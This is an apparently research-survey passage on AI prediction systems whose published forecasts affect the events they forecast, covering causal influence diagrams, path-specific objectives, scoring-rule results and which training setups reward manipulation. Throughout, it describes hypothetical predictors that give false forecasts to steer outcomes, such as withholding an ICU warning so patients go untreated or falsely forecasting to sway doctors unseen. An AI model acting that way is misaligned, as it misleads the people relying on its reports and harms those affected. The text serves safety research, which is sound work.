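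That addition is a prediction about behavior and doesn't follow from the diagram. The diagram describes the reward during training, which many different systems could have earned. One of them might start using its forecasts to influence events once it can, as Hudson suggests.

If people read the forecast and act on it before the developers score it, the diagram gains an arrow from forecast to event, completing the chain forecast → event → score. In an example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a question-answering system's forecast of bankruptcy is self-fulfilling because it scares off investors. A more detailed diagram of this example, forecast → investors' trades → bankruptcy → score, admits an instrumental control incentive on the trades as well as on the bankruptcy. But neither diagram shows whether the system would score better by causing bankruptcies or by preventing them, which depends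 on the functions relating the variables.

The developers could remove the incentive by breaking either link in the causal chain from forecast to event to score. They could keep the forecast secret until the event is over, which removes the arrow from forecast to event and gives the diagram the same form as the one for past events. Or they could publish the forecast and give the system a fixed reward whatever happens, which removes the arrow from event to score.

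Sealing the forecast removes the incentive to manipulate the event only if the diagram is right that the forecast stays sealed. The event still affects the score, so it still has positive value of control, and if an employee leaks the forecast to a trader, the forecast can again affect the score through the event. With a fixed reward, a leak makes no difference because the system has nothing to gain from the event, but the system also has no reason to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure design chooses at random between sealing the forecast and fixing the reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent this design as a twin diagram in which the reward comes from a copy of the world where nobody reads the answer.

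### Path-specific objectives

Developers can also leave the forecast unsealed, let it have its effects, and change what they reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call *delicate* variables, which are easy to harm by deliberate manipulation and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs might be delicate. The price of an asset might be too, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation.

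The designer first chooses a default action, such as publishing nothing, and works out what value the protected variable would take after it. The designer then rewards each possible action as if the protected variable had taken that value, whatever the action really did to it. Reward that flows through other variables still counts. The training diagram then has no chain from the action through the protected variable to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

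Farquhar and colleagues show how this works in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The designer then makes the person's position the protected variable and holds it at "on the path" when computing rewards. Pushing the person no longer makes the short path worth anything, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still sees this and takes the short path.

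Suppose the toy in the shop with hurrying shoppers has an even chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast. If the developers score the system against what would happen without a forecast, a forecast of 90 percent has an expected loss of 0.41 and a forecast of 50 percent has 0.25. The system therefore publishes 50 percent, which in this shop happens to stay correct once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's company would earn 6 if nobody published a forecast and 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A predictor with a path-specific objective would announce 6, which is accurate only if nobody publishes a forecast, so people who want to know what the company will actually earn would get the wrong number.

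Once the forecast is out, nobody can observe the outcome that would have followed the default. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't recover the path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions, although a simulation can. For a single forecast, developers can observe the default outcome if there is an erasure event, but otherwise they have to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or holding that variable at its present value.

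In a simulation of content recommendation, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see, all three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Each reduced accuracy only slightly and increased training time by less than 15 percent. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because any recommendation in this simulation changes the user.

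A system can systematically influence a protected variable even if it has no incentive to. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticized the recommender example on related grounds in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Farquhar and colleagues discuss how this can happen when the variable is statistically related to the reward. For example, the posts a user currently finds most interesting might also be the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender that served the user's current tastes would do as much damage as one that tried to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore count path-specific objectives as safe only where the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

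### What the diagrams miss

The theorems concern optimal policies, so an analyst can study incentives without fully understanding how a system works inside, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. For the same reason, the results may not describe any particular trained system. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call the assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. A diagram of the reward cannot show which policy training will tend to find.

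A greater risk in practice is a missing arrow. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing can't affect another, which is a stronger assumption than drawing an arrow to show that it might. All the reassuring results depend on the arrows that the modeler left out. For the sealed forecast, a diagram with no arrow from forecast to event assumes that the forecast can't affect the event through leaks, a second oracle's published answer or the computer's hardware. If the system can send emails while researching its answer, the modeler also needs a node for those emails. For example, if a press office hears of a rumor from the system and then denies it, the emails affect the score through the chain emails → denial → score, which doesn't pass through the forecast.

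Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue that designers know many of the arrows because they built the system and its objective. This claim is plausible for arrows into the score, since the developers wrote the scoring rule. It's less convincing for effects on the outside world, and even a closed system can behave in ways people don't expect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A player could in principle use this to rewrite the score, but few modelers would think to draw an arrow for it.

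Carey and colleagues also warn about proxy variables. Suppose developers reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. This removes the incentive to influence the user's later opinions, but only if the model's predictions don't include the effects of changed opinions. If the model learned from users who had already read many posts, it may still reward the recommender for clicks gained by changing users' opinions. The same problem arises if developers score a forecaster against the estimate of an expert who has read the forecast.

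A system acts on its beliefs, which may differ from the true diagram. A predictor that wrongly thinks nobody reads its forecasts has no reason to steer events, even though it could, and one that wrongly thinks traders follow its forecasts might try to steer events and fail. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues also note that the method assumes systems choose decisions based on what those decisions cause. If a predictor instead treats its own forecast as evidence about the world, the diagram could misrepresent its incentives.

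### Longer sequences and later work

The main theorems cover a single decision, but *MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to sequences of decisions. Its method trains an agent on the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's approval of that action, and gives it no reward for what happens later. An ordinary reinforcement learner (a system trained by trial and error to maximize its total reward) has a control incentive on every later state and reward. *MONA* proves that an agent trained with its method has a control incentive only on the next state and the two rewards computed from it.

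In forecasting, this would remove the reward for giving a bad answer now to make next week's question easier. It would not remove the incentive to influence this week's event if people act on the forecast before the developers score it, because that event is part of the immediate result. The agent would also have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making its forecast sound careful.

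*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) includes an algorithm that automates part of drawing the diagrams. It starts from a causal graph and a division of total value into local contributions. It then creates a value node for each variable that contributes something and draws arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. For an outcome-scored predictor, this is the part of the diagram that the developers already know best. The algorithm needs a suitable causal graph as input, so it can't detect that a forecast leaks to traders.

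Researchers still use the diagrams to state new problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting a system to report what it knows, the problem behind the example of the stolen diamond and the screened camera. A diagram with separate nodes for the diamond and its image shows that only the image has an arrow into the score, which makes the image another possible target for steering. A single node for "the outcome" would hide this difference.

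## Forecasts that are acted on before they are scored

A causal influence diagram can show that a published forecast affects its own score by influencing the event, but it can't show which forecast scores best, because that depends on how strongly people react and in which direction. The *response function* f(p) gives the probability of the event once people have seen the forecast p. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows f but the people who choose the scoring rule don't.

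Since the event now happens with probability f(p), the expected Brier loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² − 2p f(p) + f(p)

which also equals

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

These are the same two terms as for an event that nobody can influence, except that f(p) replaces the fixed probability q. The report therefore affects both terms, and the predictor can often reduce the second by more than it increases the first.

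### A weak response

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of whether a struggling theater will close this year. A gloomy forecast puts off donors, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.2 + 0.4p, which gives 1/3, and its expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. For any other report the loss is

p² − 2p(0.2 + 0.4p) + 0.2 + 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.2p²

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0, where it is 0.20. The predictor therefore gets its best score by announcing that the theater is certain to survive, even though the theater then has a one in five chance of closing. This improves the score only slightly, but it makes the forecast wrong by 20 percentage points.

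The theater benefits from this false optimism, since an honest forecast would leave it with a 1/3 chance of closing. Another theater could be harmed. If f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast is 2/3, but the predictor gets its best expected score by announcing that closure is certain, which raises the chance of closing to 0.8.

The report also loses information. With a slope of 0.4, the best report is 0 for every theater whose self-consistent forecast is 1/3 or lower. A donor who reads "0 percent" can't tell a theater with no chance of closing from one with a 20 percent chance.

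### A strong response

Now suppose the forecast is about whether a new messaging app will reach a million users. People join if they expect others to join, and f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. For a general report the loss is

0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. The only honest forecast is the worst one the predictor could give. Reports of 0 and 1 both have a loss of 0.10, so the predictor is indifferent between an app that almost certainly fails and one that almost certainly succeeds.

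A trivial difference could break the tie. If f(p) were 0.101 + 0.8p, the predictor would do best to report 1, and the app would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding. If f(p) were 0.099 + 0.8p, the predictor would do best to report 0, and the chance would be about 10 percent. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the more personal example of prediction markets on whether a named person will find a romantic partner. A high price suggests that the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, and either could influence who contacts them.

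### A false report and a changed world

Hudson treats the false report and the changed world as separate risks. The two examples differ in which is worse:

| | Theater | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| Response function | 0.2 + 0.4p | 0.1 + 0.8p |
| Self-consistent forecast (loss) | 1/3 (0.222) | 0.5 (0.25) |
| Best-scoring report (loss) | 0 (0.20) | 0 or 1 (0.10) |
| Chance of the event after that report | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
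| Error in the report | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in the event's chance, compared with an honest forecast | 0.13 | 0.4 |

More influence can make a report more accurate. When f is a straight line with a slope between one half and 1, the best report is always 0 or 1, and its error is at most (1 − slope)/2. At a slope of 0.99, the forecast is off by no more than half a percentage point, because people act almost exactly as forecast. Someone who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would rate this predictor very highly, even though its forecasts were determining the outcomes.

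### When the best-scoring forecast is honest

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. At least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, and exactly one exists if the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant below 1. The theater example shows that a predictor may give a different forecast even when only one is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that choosing another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't solve this. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another report scores better.

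The proof starts from the extreme case f(p) = p, where the event's probability always equals the forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, some other forecast p′ then scores better than the chosen forecast p*. Pulling the event's probability slightly towards p*, whatever the forecast, makes p* the only self-consistent forecast. But scores change smoothly, so if the pull is weak enough, p′ still scores better than p*.

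Such cases aren't rare exceptions. Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post that became the basis of the paper, derive a formula for any best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1. For the Brier loss it becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the report is exactly one half or the response is exactly flat at that point. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that an honest forecast lands on such a point is zero. (The result leaves out forecasts of 0 and 1, which can be honest. If f(p) = 0.4p, a forecast of 0 makes the event impossible and has no loss at all.) Even a forecast that satisfies the formula may be a bad choice for the predictor, as 50 percent is for the messaging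 app.

The formula also implies that when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the predictor exaggerates, moving its report away from 50 percent. The blog post compares the predictor to a trader who already holds many bets on a candidate. Overpaying for one more bet loses money by itself, but if the purchase makes the candidate look stronger and so more likely to win, the earlier bets gain value.

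When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the predictor understates the event's probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an election in which a candidate's supporters stay home if the forecast says victory is nearly certain. Suppose the candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning after a forecast of 50 percent, and more confident forecasts in either direction move that chance towards 50 percent. The self-consistent forecast, which equals the chance of winning that it produces, is then about 73 percent. The predictor gets a better expected score by forecasting 68 percent, because more supporters then vote and the candidate's chance rises to 76 percent.

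### How large the error can be

For the Brier loss, the error is at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of the response function. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(2 − 2L) of the self-consistent forecast. The theater example, with a slope of 0.4, reaches both limits, with an error of 0.2 and a distance of 1/3 from the self-consistent forecast.

The logarithmic score has a smaller maximum error, about 0.22L. Its penalty for a forecast of 0 is also unlimited if the event happens, so the predictor would never rate the theater as completely safe. It would forecast about an 18 percent chance of closure, and the actual chance would be about 27 percent.

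Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for 948 of them (the other runs took too long). The average error, the square root of the summed squared errors across the five outcomes, was 0.10, and a quarter of the reports had errors above 0.138. The errors were usually far below the theoretical maximum. They depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how strongly people responded.

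These numbers come from simulations of toy worlds in which the predictor compares the expected score of every possible report. A predictor that learns only to match past outcomes can behave quite differently. Nobody has measured the slope of f for a range of real forecasts, so we can't use the simulations to estimate how wrong published forecasts would typically be.

The bank run from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how much the choice of report can matter. Its response function is

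f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have a loss of 0.09, but a predictor free to report anything would do best to forecast a run with 100 percent probability. That forecast produces a run with probability 0.946 and has a loss of 0.054. The best report at the low end is about 3 percent, with a loss of 0.078.

### Attempts to repair the score

For yes-or-no events, some strictly proper rules can keep the error as small as the designer likes. They make expected scores curve so sharply that a predictor soon loses more than it gains by moving away from an honest forecast. But to keep the theater forecast within one percentage point of the truth, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues propose would penalize a small error near 75 percent almost 500 million times as heavily as the same error near 25 percent. They prove that penalties vary exponentially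 under every proper rule with a comparably strong guarantee. A system trained on such a rule might learn very little about events in the range where errors are penalized lightly.

Their rule also still favors the highest self-consistent forecast, which for the bank means a run. A mirror-image version would favor the lowest. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When people respond only weakly to the forecast, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of their response.

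Chan considers audits whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and the true probability. If the newspaper's predictor faced an expected penalty equal to the squared distance between its report and 1/3, its best report would rise from 0 to about 28 percent. A heavier penalty would bring the report closer to 1/3, but under a strictly proper rule no finite penalty would bring it all the way. Chan finds that combining audits with a flat fee would work, because the predictor would then gain nothing from the event. But the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan doesn't know how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

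A more direct approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose charging the predictor only for the first term of the expected loss, (p − f(p))². The developers don't know f(p), but they can estimate this term if they observe several events after the same forecast. If a share m of n events happened, the penalty is

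(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (p − f(p))², even with only two events. If the newspaper published the same forecast for several similar messaging apps, a report of 50 percent would have an average penalty of zero and a report of 0 or 100 percent would have an average penalty of 0.01, so the predictor would score best by being honest. But there are seldom several similar elections or bank runs to score together, and the method doesn't distinguish between self-consistent forecasts. All three forecasts for the bank would have an average penalty of zero, so something other than the score would determine which one the predictor gave.

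### Warnings that defeat themselves

People often want a forecast so that they can prevent the event, and if they succeed, the forecast looks bad. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast for these patients can match the risk that results from it, because any forecast up to 70 percent leads to a risk of 90 percent, and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 20 percent.

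The predictor scores best by forecasting exactly 70 percent. That forecast doesn't sound reassuring, but it is the highest one that leaves the doctors' behavior unchanged. Its expected Brier loss is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. A forecast just above the threshold would get the patient extra care and have an expected loss of about 0.41. The predictor therefore scores better by withholding the warning, and seventy more of every hundred such patients die.

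Boeken and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a simplified epidemic. If the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. They suggest asking for two forecasts, one for each policy. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

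This works only if the forecast affects the number of cases solely through the policy. If an alarming forecast also persuades people to stay home on their own, the forecast for "no distancing order" still changes what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about how people respond, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the stated condition blocks all influence of the forecast on the event.

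Conditional forecasts also give the predictor a new way to influence decisions. In the hospital, it could honestly forecast a 90 percent risk without extra care and falsely forecast an even higher risk with it. The doctors would then see no point in extra care, and the predictor's loss would be 0.09. If both forecasts were honest, the patient would get the extra care and the loss would be 0.16. Nobody would discover the false forecast from the results, because nobody would receive the extra care.

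Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general prevent predictors from manipulating the outcomes they forecast, even when correct conditional forecasts exist. One alternative is to pay the predictor mainly for outcomes the decision-maker wants, as when a hospital pays it if a patient survives. Adding a small payment for accuracy then makes honesty about the chosen action the predictor's best strategy, provided this payment can't outweigh what the predictor would lose if a worse action were chosen. The predictor still has an interest in the outcome, but one the hospital chose. Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they want well enough to write such a reward, and instead proposes making predictors compete.

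### Which questions a low-bandwidth oracle can answer

If the score can't be made safe for every response, the people asking can restrict their questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend *top answer preserving* questions for their low-bandwidth oracle, because its short list of answers can still include self-fulfilling ones. Testing a question for this condition involves adding a blank answer to the list, equivalent to saying nothing. The question passes if the answer with the highest expected reward would be the same after a blank as it is when the oracle really answers.

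Suppose a cinema chain asks an oracle which of three films will sell the most tickets this weekend. If the oracle gave no answer, the films would sell 900,000, 400,000 and 300,000 tickets. Whichever film the oracle names sells 50,000 more. The first film wins whichever one is named, so this question passes even though the answer affects sales.

A question about which of three little-known stocks will rise most this week could easily fail, because the oracle's answer could decide the winner. If the stocks would rise by 2, 1.5 and 1 percent without an answer, but investors rush to buy whichever one the oracle names and push it up another 5 percentage points, any of the three would win if named. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward for this kind of question that ranges from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. The oracle would earn the full 1 whichever stock it named.

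Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also changes its incentives in the intensive care unit. Suppose the doctors ask only whether the patient will die, give extra care if the oracle says "yes", and reward it with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the doctors see a blank answer, the patient has a 90 percent risk of dying, so "yes" is the best answer. If they see the oracle's answer, "yes" is right 20 percent of the time and "no" is right 10 percent of the time. "Yes" is still the best answer, so the question passes, and the oracle gives the warning that the predictor of probabilities withheld.

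The question would fail if the treatment were better. If treatment cut the risk to 5 percent, "yes" would be right only 5 percent of the time, and the oracle would score better by saying "no" and leaving the patient untreated. The doctors can't tell from the wording whether the question will fail. They would need to know beforehand how well the treatment works and how reliably their colleagues act on a warning.

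## Which training setups reward influence on the outcome

A predictor that compares the expected scores of all possible reports will report that the struggling theater is certain to survive. Developers usually train predictors without this comparison, by adjusting them slightly after each outcome. Some ways of calculating the adjustment reward the predictor for influencing the event, while others leave that influence out.

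### Two terms in the gradient

Gradient descent moves a forecast in whichever direction lowers the loss. If people react to the forecast, raising p slightly changes the expected Brier loss at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first term is the direct effect of the forecast on the loss, with the chance of the event held at f(p). It is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. The second term is the forecast's effect on the loss through the chance of the event. The factor f′(p) is how quickly the event becomes more likely as the forecast rises, and 1 − 2p is how much more the predictor loses from a "yes" than from a "no". This term is zero if nobody reacts to the forecast. Setting the sum to zero gives p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½), which a best-scoring report satisfies.

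The two response functions from before, 0.2 + 0.4p for the theater and 0.1 + 0.8p for the messaging app, give:

| | Theater | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 1.2p − 0.4 | 0.4p − 0.2 |
| Second term | 0.4 − 0.8p | 0.8 − 1.6p |
| Sum | 0.4p | 0.6 − 1.2p |
| Following the first term leads to | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Following the sum leads to | 0 | 0 or 1 |

For the theater, the sum is positive at every forecast above zero, so gradient descent lowers the forecast to zero. For the app, the sum is zero at 0.5, but the loss is highest there, so a forecast slightly above or below 0.5 moves further away from it.

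In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derive the same split for any model whose use changes its own data. For example, a bank that counts applicants' open credit lines when assessing them for loans may lead people to open more. They regard the missing second term as a defect of ordinary training, and their algorithm restores it by comparing the data from successive versions of the model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also restores the term, but estimates it by perturbing the model slightly. Including the term makes sense for a bank that wants the lowest possible loss, but in an oracle it is the incentive that safety researchers want to keep out.

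### Supervised updates ignore the second term

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast p for a theater, waits until the end of the year, when the outcome y is known to be 0 or 1, and then makes an ordinary supervised update. The training software differentiates (p − y)² with y as a constant, gets 2(p − y), and moves p a little towards y. The average of this gradient over the outcomes that follow the forecast is 2(p − f(p)), which is the first term alone. The forecast influenced y, but the software reads y as a number from a file, so the calculation doesn't include that influence.

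Programmers can also use a *stop-gradient*, which tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson showed in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) that when a stop-gradient is applied to the outcome, a predictor's forecast can stop changing only when it is self-consistent.

If each update moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome, its average distance from the self-consistent forecast shrinks by 6 percent per theater, or 2 percent per app. Starting from 90 percent, the average forecast comes within one percentage point after 66 theaters or 183 apps. (This assumes that all the theaters are alike, and all the apps. Individual outcomes also keep jolting the forecast unless the steps get smaller.)

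Treutlein and Hudson prove that these updates converge to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the response function's slope there is below 1. The bank threatened by a run had three self-consistent forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 percent, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. Supervised training therefore moves the forecast away from 60 percent. A forecast of 61 percent produces runs slightly more than 61 percent of the time, so training raises the forecast until it settles at 90 percent. The score had no part in selecting 90 percent, so this isn't steering.

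The second term can reverse the result. From a starting forecast of 55 percent, supervised updates lead on average to 10 percent, while the full gradient leads to 100 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues think supervised updates could be safer, because accidents such as the starting point, rather than optimization, determine which self-consistent forecast the predictor reaches. These accidents still have consequences, since supervised updates from a starting forecast of 65 percent would have ended in a probable run.

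The intensive care unit had no self-consistent forecast, because patients got extra care only if their forecast risk exceeded 70 percent. Training the model in small supervised steps would keep the forecast hovering around 70 percent. Over time the average forecast has to match the death rate, so about 29 percent of patients would get extra care. If the predictor maximized its score instead, no patients would get extra care. If the hospital completely refitted the model after each large batch of patients, the forecast would alternate between 90 and 20 percent forever. Izzo and colleagues give a similar example of retraining that never settles.

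### Reinforcement learning on live outcomes includes it

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat forecasts that earned a high reward, without needing a formula for how the forecasts led to the reward. If the outcome was still undecided when the system gave its forecast, the reward reflects any effect the forecast had on the event.

Suppose the newspaper's system forecasts 20 percent for some theaters and 40 percent for others just like them. If every theater had a fixed one in three chance of closing, the 40 percent forecast would do better, with an expected loss of 0.227 against 0.240. But donors read the forecasts, and their response changes the chance of closing. The actual expected losses are 0.232 for 40 percent and 0.208 for 20 percent, so training reinforces the lower forecast, and then even lower ones. Treutlein and Hudson note that two standard methods train the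 predictor toward the score-maximizing forecast: policy gradients, which raise the probability of well-rewarded answers, and Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate.

Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself reward influence on the outcome. If a question resolved before the system answered, the forecast couldn't have changed the outcome, so training rewards only accuracy. Training does reward influence if the outcome was still open when people read the forecast, even if the question has closed by the time of training. This happens, for example, when developers collect last year's published forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well.

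To reward influence on the outcome, training must also score each forecast against its own outcome. Some methods for training language models generate several forecasts for one question and score them all against the same result. Comparing those forecasts with each other holds the event fixed, which leaves only the first term.

### Six setups compared

The table assumes that the system can't tamper with the stored answers or the scoring program.

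| Setup | Does it reward influence on events? | Over what period? | At which step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline supervised learning | No | None | The update treats a past outcome as a constant |
| Repeated supervised retraining on live data | No, although forecasts change the data | None | The update treats each new outcome as a constant |
| Offline reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | None | The reward varies with the forecast, but the outcome can't |
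| Live reinforcement learning | Yes | From a forecast to its own resolution | The update reinforces forecasts that came before good scores |
| Live reward summed over several rounds | Yes, including influence on later events and questions | From a forecast to the last round in the sum | The update credits each forecast with later scores |
| Choosing among models by live accuracy | Yes, even if the models' own training did not | The whole trial | The developers decide which model to keep |

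The second row covers the usual subject of research on performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a loop in which developers optimize a model, deploy it, and find that the data have shifted. The shift can be large even if nothing in the loop rewards the model for causing it.

Summing the reward over several rounds creates an incentive to manipulate even when a forecast can't affect its own event. Suppose a predictor forecasts each month whether a town will exceed its water limit, and the chance is 50 percent. People see the forecast too late to change that month's use, but a forecast of 100 percent would alarm the council into rationing from the next month on, which would cut the chance of exceeding the limit to 5 percent. The false alarm raises this month's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.5 and saves 0.2025 in every later month.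 The predictor therefore does best to say 50 percent if its reward covers only the current month, but to raise the alarm if it covers at least two further months.

Such a predictor may also have an incentive to influence which questions people ask it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that a system maximizing its total accuracy would score best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimizing its total inaccuracy would score best if it were never asked anything. These two objectives can differ only in whether developers score each forecast as one minus its Brier loss or as the negative of that loss.

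### Choosing among models

Developers usually compare several trained models and deploy the best one, and this selection can reward influence on the outcome even when no individual training update does.

Suppose developers have two predictors for messaging apps. An honest version settled at 50 percent through supervised updates, and a confident version has a bug that rounds every forecast up to 100 percent. The developers try each version in a different group of similar cities, where people read its forecasts, and compare the losses. The honest version has a loss of 0.25 and the confident one averages 0.10, so they keep the confident version. About sixteen apps per version would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The developers don't have to intend to select for influence, and neither version has to represent the effect of its forecasts. For theaters, where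 the choice is between forecasts of 1/3 and 0, the same comparison would take about 1,500 theaters per version.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the terms for this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is *present* if a behavior would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* otherwise. They worry that developers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it through an apparently harmless change to training. In their experiments, the change was population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about automatic searches for good training settings. If each setting is scored by the loss it accumulates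 on live events, the search will favor settings that produce influential predictors, even if training itself uses stop-gradients.

Alternatively, the developers could publish only one version's forecasts and score both versions on the same events. If people read the honest version's forecast of 50 percent, half the apps succeed, and the confident version does worse, with a loss of 0.50 against 0.25. But if people read the confident version's forecast of 100 percent, 90 percent of the apps succeed and the confident version wins again, because 50 percent is now wrong. The developers would therefore have to choose carefully which version the public sees during the trial.

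The choice of benchmark also affects whether influence is rewarded. Treutlein and Hudson compare a predictor with an imaginary expert who knows the probabilities that the predictor's own forecasts brought about. The newspaper's honest forecast of 1/3 for the theater can't be beaten by that standard. If the expert could instead publish forecasts and donors reacted to them, the honest forecast would fall short by 0.022 per theater, and only a predictor that exploited its influence could match the expert.

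### What past outcomes leave undecided

Offline training doesn't reward influence, but it also doesn't determine what the system will do once people start to read its forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes this argument about an oracle trained on historical data. No forecast in the training data affected the event it predicted, so policies that treat such effects very differently all get the same score.

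Take the theater again, and suppose it has a 30 percent chance of closing if nobody publishes a forecast. Here are three policies that would be indistinguishable on past events:

- Forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. This gives 30 percent.
- Report a probability that matches the system's own belief, including how readers will react. This gives 33 percent.
- Report whatever maximizes the expected score. This gives 0.

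More historical data won't help, because the policies agree on all of it.

The post describes another ambiguity that would matter if the system could also act. A system might aim for the best expected score at the moment it makes a forecast, or it might aim for the forecast to look good in hindsight. If the second kind of system could intervene before the question resolved, it would try to make its earlier forecast come true. A predictor that only outputs numbers never gets that chance in training, so we can't tell from its training scores which kind it is.

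Training might favor honesty anyway. Both the honest policy and the score-maximizing policy have to estimate the probability, but the score-maximizing policy also has to calculate what to report. Under a proper scoring rule, that extra calculation doesn't improve the score on any training example, so if training favors simpler policies, it should leave the calculation out. This argument seems reasonable for a system that learns only to forecast. It's less convincing for a general-purpose model that already searches among possible answers for other tasks, since the extra step would then add very little complexity.

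Treutlein and Hudson show how small the internal difference could be. In their imagined system, one part estimates the chance of the event given the forecast, and the other picks the best forecast given that estimate. If each part takes the other's output as fixed, the only forecast for the theater consistent with both parts is 1/3. If the part that picks the forecast accounts for how the estimate will change in response, it picks 0. On past events the estimate never depends on the forecast, so both designs would have behaved identically.

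In the comments on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a reader asked why the post spent so long on far-sighted oracles, since the reader thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the post's writers agreed that myopia was more likely than not, but said that "there is no gradient pushing towards it" and that nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter thought developers would lose myopia in practice as soon as they trained the model on human feedback.

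### Why training may miss the best policy

A system may not steer the outcome even if its training rewards steering. The calculations for live reinforcement learning give only the direction of the average update. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a revealed incentive from one that a learner pursues, and list limited capacity, too little data and chance as reasons a learner might not pursue a revealed incentive.

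Noise makes small effects hard to learn. In the theater example, forecasts of 20 and 40 percent differ in expected loss by only 0.024, while the loss on a single theater can easily differ from its average by ten times that. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only with about 570 theaters at each forecast. Reinforcement learning doesn't require statistical significance, and a slight bias can add up over many updates, but with a few dozen theaters, chance would matter far more than the donors' reactions.

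Better estimators help only partly. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives a standard way to write the second term as an average over observed data, with each loss weighted by how much more common that observation would become if the model changed slightly. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) finds that this estimate gets less reliable when the model's effect on the data is strong, and proposes a steadier one for cases where the data shift in a known way. The problem is worse for a live forecaster than in these models, because real questions differ from each other and may take months to resolve.

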